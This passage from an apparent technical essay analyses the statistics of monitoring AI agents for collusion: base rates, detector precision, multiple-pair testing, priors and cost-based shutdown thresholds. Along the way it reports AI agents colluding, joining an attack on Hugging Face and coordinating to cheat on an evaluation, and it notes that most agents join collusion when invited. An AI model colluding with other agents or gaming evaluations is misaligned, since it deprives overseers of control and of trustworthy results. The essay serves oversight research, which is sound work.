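
| Collusive runs in 10,000 | Correct and false flags (86% recall, 1% false positives) | Precision | Correct and false flags (70% recall, 0.1% false positives) | Precision |
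|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 and 100 | 0.9% | 0.7 and 10 | 7% |
| 10 | 8.6 and 100 | 8% | 7 and 10 | 41% |
| 100 | 86 and 99 | 46% | 70 and 10 | 88% |
| 1,000 | 860 and 90 | 91% | 700 and 9 | 99% |

Better recall would hardly raise precision in the second row. A detector that caught all 10 collusive runs at a 1% false-positive rate would still have a precision of only 9%. For half of the flags to be correct, the likelihood ratio must be at least (1 − p)/p, which is 999 in this deployment. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) applies the same bound to tools that predict whether defendants will commit violent crimes before trial. Because 2% to 5% of defendants are rearrested for violence, such a tool needs a ratio of 19 to 49, but existing tools reach about 2 to 6. Pollanen also shows that recalibrating the scores does not help, because it does not change how the cases are ranked.

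People often overlook this arithmetic. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of a breast cancer test that detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those the test flags have it. Physicians sometimes put that figure at 80%. An operator could similarly read a flag from the detector above as an 86% chance of collusion.

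### The mix of innocent runs

Published evaluations rarely show this problem because their test sets contain so many attacks. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) examined eleven evaluations of detectors for compromised or misbehaving agents, in which attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. One of the paper's own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, but at an attack rate of 2% its precision was 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each correct one. At an attack rate of 50%, the same detector would have had a precision of about 80%.

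Precision also depends on what share of the harmless runs resemble attacks. When Abbasi and colleagues varied this share, precision at a 2% attack rate ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%.

The 1% false-positive rate in the constructed deployment is also an average over different kinds of innocent runs. Mohsin and Rahman's main test set had 1,900 innocent runs, so a 1% rate means 19 false alarms. Roughly 15 of these came from the 300 runs in which agents refused an instruction to collude, about 5% of which the probe flagged. It flagged only about 0.25% of the other 1,600 runs. A deployment in which nobody sends agents such instructions might therefore see 25 false alarms instead of 100, which would raise the precision from 8% to about 26%. An operator would probably want to know about a refused instruction anyway, since somebody must have planted it.

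The false-positive rate at the stricter threshold is uncertain. Mohsin and Rahman point out that a rate of 0.1% in a test set of 3,894 innocent runs amounts to four false alarms. Four alarms are compatible with a true rate between 0.03% and 0.26%, so the 41% precision could be as high as 71% or as low as 21%. Their probe trained on free choices, which relies less on the instruction, caught 24% of attempts at this threshold. In the constructed deployment, it would miss seven or eight of the ten collusive runs, and 19% of its flags would be correct.

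### One hundred agents and 4,950 pairs

So far each run has had a single score, but an operator who wants to know which agents are colluding has to test many pairs. One hundred agents form 100 × 99/2 = 4,950 pairs. If nobody is colluding, an operator who flags every pair with a p-value below 0.001 will flag about five pairs on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.999⁴⁹⁵⁰, or 99.3%. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses the corresponding chance that mass surveillance flags at least one innocent person.

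Even small groups have the problem. Molinari and Bettineschi searched committees of four agents for a pair whose activations shared a concept, such as concealment, that was absent from the activations of the other two. The colluding pair met this test in 35 of 50 collusive runs, but at least one of the six pairs also met it in 4 of 50 honest runs.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false flag below 10%, each of the 4,950 pairs needs a p-value of 0.1/4,950 (about 0.00002) or lower. A permutation test needs about 49,500 shuffles to produce a value that low, so Murtuza's 2,000 would be too few.

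The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict because it limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of flags that are false. To keep this rate at or below 10%, the analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position j at which the p-value is at most 0.1 × j/4,950, and flags all pairs up to that position. For example, if the twentieth-smallest p-value is below 0.0004, the procedure flags at least 20 pairs.

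This guarantee holds if the tests are independent or positively dependent in a certain sense, as Wang (2022) proves in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*. The Benjamini–Yekutieli version allows any dependence but divides the threshold by 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/4,950, which is about 9. According to *Dependence correction of multiple tests with applications to sparsity* (2019), this correction greatly reduces statistical power when there are many tests. Wang and Ramdas (2020), in *False discovery rate control with e-values*, avoid the correction by ranking likelihood ratios instead of p-values.

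| Method | Quantity kept below 10% | Requirement for flagging 20 of 4,950 pairs | Dependence allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | Chance of any false flag | Each p-value at most 0.00002 | Any |
| Benjamini–Hochberg | Expected share of false flags | Each p-value at most 0.0004 | None, or positive |
| Benjamini–Yekutieli | Expected share of false flags | Each p-value at most 0.00004 | Any |
| Wang and Ramdas | Expected share of false flags | Each likelihood ratio at least 2,475 | Any |

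Tests on copies of one model are dependent for two reasons. Each agent belongs to 99 pairs, so one agent with unusual habits can make many pairs look suspicious. The copies also share weights and prompts, and perhaps a random seed, so whatever makes one pair match by chance may make all of them match. In the extreme case, all 4,950 tests give the same result. The average number of false pairs per group is still about five, but only because every pair is flagged in one group in a thousand and none are flagged in the rest. An operator who sees 300 suspicious pairs should therefore not treat them as 300 independent pieces of evidence.

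The operator can measure this dependence directly by running many groups of the same copies, with no contact between copies, and recording the highest pair score in each group. A threshold that only 5% of these groups exceed accounts for both the number of pairs and their dependence. No correction can fix p-values that come from a wrong null model, such as one that omits the copies' shared preference for a particular option.

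A Bayesian analysis accounts for the number of pairs in the prior. Suppose there is a 1 in 10 chance that exactly one of the 4,950 pairs is colluding, and each pair is equally likely to be colluding. Each pair then has a prior of 1 in 49,500. Even if the test flags every colluding pair and has a false-positive rate of 0.001, a flagged pair has only about a 2% chance of colluding.

Limiting the false discovery rate requires very small p-values, although it seems to remove the need for a prior. If the operator of the 10,000 runs compares each run with 3,894 honest ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/3,895. With a limit of 10%, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure then flags nothing unless at least 26 runs score higher than every honest run, so ten collusive runs would not be enough, however high they scored.

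### Sources for a prior

The first table assumes different numbers of collusive runs, and past incidents are one source of evidence an operator can use to choose among them. About 700 of OpenAI's agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, and Molinari and Bettineschi cite a case from September 2026 in which 100 agents at Google DeepMind coordinated around an exploit to cheat on an evaluation. Calculating a rate from these counts also requires the number of agents that could have done the same. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands, so the rate in that deployment was 3.5% if there were 20,000 and 0.8% if there were 90,000. But the 700 agents influenced one another, so for estimating the rate in another company's deployment, they are closer to one observation than to 700. Incident counts also leave out collusion that nobody noticed.

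Laboratory rates are much higher. When Mohsin and Rahman instructed agents to collude but let them choose whether to do so, 1,802 of 2,362 (76%) joined, counting any agent that agreed in private, voted for the colluders' option, or did both. Only 674 (29%) did both.

This experiment estimates how often agents collude when they have an explicit invitation, and the verification game does the same for agents with a strong incentive to break a rule. An operator also has to estimate how often such situations arise:

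P(collusion) = P(opportunity) × P(collusion | opportunity)

If one run in 1,000 contains such an invitation and 76% of those runs become collusive, about 8 runs in 10,000 are collusive. The formula leaves out collusion that starts in any other way. The share of runs that contain an invitation is usually harder to estimate than the share of those runs that become collusive.

Some researchers borrow a rate from a related problem. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions before an agent takes them, assumes that 8% of cases are unethical. This figure is an estimate of the share of user queries that are malicious, and *PreAct-Bench* acknowledges that it is only the closest available proxy for misbehaviour by models. Another option is expert judgement, which Bajari and Ye used for highway bids, but for AI agents it would be mostly a guess.

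The best way to estimate the rate of collusion is probably to audit a random sample of the operator's own runs. If a thorough review of 300 randomly chosen runs finds no collusion, the true rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 such reviews. When collusion is rare, the number of flagged runs is a poor substitute for an audit. The detector would flag about 100 of 10,000 runs, give or take 10, if none were collusive, and about 108 if ten were. An error of a tenth of a percentage point in the assumed false-positive rate would change the expected count by a similar amount. One thousand collusive runs would be easy to notice because they would raise the count to about 950.

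Rates also change in response to enforcement. Chassang and Ortner note that if a law deters all misbehaviour, nobody can measure how much there would be without it. A low rate under close monitoring is therefore a poor prior for a deployment with less monitoring.

### Reporting results over a range of priors

An investigator can report the likelihood ratio separately and show the posterior probability for several priors, as the first table does, so that readers can use the row they find plausible. This answers much of the reasonable objection that, with estimates this uncertain, any prior is arbitrary and an investigator could choose one to get the desired answer.

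Reporting the prior at which the conclusion changes is often easier than choosing a single prior. A flag with a likelihood ratio of 86 makes collusion more likely than not if more than 1 run in 87 is collusive. For a flag with a ratio of 700, the threshold is 1 run in 701. An operator who can't choose between priors of 2% and 5% doesn't have to, because both are above these thresholds. If the plausible range runs from 0.1% to 5%, the operator needs more evidence than the first flag provides.

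The likelihood ratio also depends on assumptions, including the null model and how colluding agents would behave, so reporting it separately does not make it objective. An operator who shuts down a run because of a flag has acted as if the prior was high enough to justify the shutdown, even if they never stated a prior.

### Thresholds derived from costs

How high is high enough depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Suppose that shutting down an innocent run costs F, that failing to stop a collusive one costs M, and that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of collusion is q, shutting the run down has an expected cost of (1 − q) × F, while leaving it alone has an expected cost of q × M. Shutting it down is better when

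q > F / (F + M)

If a missed case of collusion is 20 times as harmful as a false accusation, the threshold for shutting down a run is a 1/21 probability of collusion, or about 5%. Most of the runs shut down just above this threshold would not involve collusion, but the policy would still minimise the expected harm.

The decision to shut down a run should depend on that run's own score, not on the average precision of all flagged runs. In the constructed deployment, the average precision of the 108 flagged runs is 8%, which is above the 5% needed to justify a shutdown. About 17 of them also pass the stricter threshold, and 41% of those are correctly flagged. The remaining 91 or so contain 1.6 collusive runs on average, which is less than 2%. If a false accusation counts as 1 and a miss as 20, shutting down all the flagged runs gives a total loss of 100 + 1.4 × 20 = 128. Shutting down only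 the 17 strongest gives 10 + 3 × 20 = 70, and doing nothing gives 200.

Different actions also have different thresholds. The following costs are again constructed, with 1,000 as the harm done by a collusive run that continues:

| Action | Cost of acting | Benefit if there is collusion | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the full record | 5 in every case | 1,000, if the review leads to a shutdown | 0.5% |
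| Shut the run down | 50 if it is innocent | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Publicly accuse the agents' owner | 900 if the accusation is false | 100 | 90% |

Reading a run's record takes little effort and does little harm to innocent agents, so it is worthwhile even when the probability of collusion is low. In the constructed deployment, that covers all the flagged runs, including the weaker ones at just under 2%, while an unflagged run has a probability of only about 0.01%. A public accusation requires a high probability, partly because a false one does lasting damage and partly because an accusation adds little once a shutdown has stopped the harm.

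A false shutdown may do harm beyond the run it stops. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) warns that harsh sanctions can make agents too cautious to cooperate even when cooperation is useful. If this effect doubled the loss from a false shutdown to 100, the threshold in the table would rise to 9%.

### A second test for flagged runs

Competition authorities already use cheap screens to choose which markets to investigate in depth. Idowu and colleagues suggest that sanctions on AI agents could also escalate, from restricting an agent to low-value interactions, through temporary removal, to a permanent ban.

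Suppose the operator applies a second test to the 108 flagged runs, for example by rerunning part of each one with a new partner. The test catches 80% of collusive runs and wrongly flags 5% of innocent ones, so a positive result has a likelihood ratio of 16. If its errors are independent of the first detector's, the odds multiply:

| Stage | Collusive runs left | Innocent runs left | Probability of collusion |
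|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |
| Flagged by the detector | 8.6 | 99.9 | 8% |
| Also positive on the second test | 6.9 | 5.0 | 58% |
| Also positive on a third test of the same strength | 5.5 | 0.25 | 96% |

After a second positive test, the evidence is strong enough to justify shutting a run down but far too weak for a public accusation. A third independent positive test would raise the probability of collusion above 90%, but by then the operator would have missed nearly half of the collusive runs. A negative second test lowers the probability from 8% to about 2%, which is below the shutdown threshold.

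These figures depend heavily on the two tests being independent. Among innocent runs, those flagged by the first detector must be no more likely than others to fail the second test, and the two results must also be unrelated among collusive runs. Another probe on the same activations would probably not meet this condition. If half of the falsely flagged runs also failed the second test, about 50 innocent runs would remain instead of 5, and the probability that a remaining run is collusive would be 12% instead of 58%.

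Both published detectors that Mohsin and Rahman tested responded to the instruction to collude, even in agents that refused it. If both flag a run, that is mostly evidence that the agents received the instruction. Rerunning a decision with a new partner is more likely to produce errors that differ from the detectors' errors, because it measures how the agents respond to a change.

The operator should therefore measure the second test's false-positive rate on innocent runs that the first detector has flagged. If the first detector has a false-positive rate of 1%, collecting 100 of these takes about 10,000 innocent runs. If people carry out the second test by reading transcripts, the operator can mix in some unflagged runs without telling them which runs were flagged. Otherwise the reviewers may find a run suspicious because the detector flagged it, and the flag would count as evidence twice.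 If the operator chooses the unflagged runs at random, it can also use the reviews of those runs to estimate how much collusion the detector misses.
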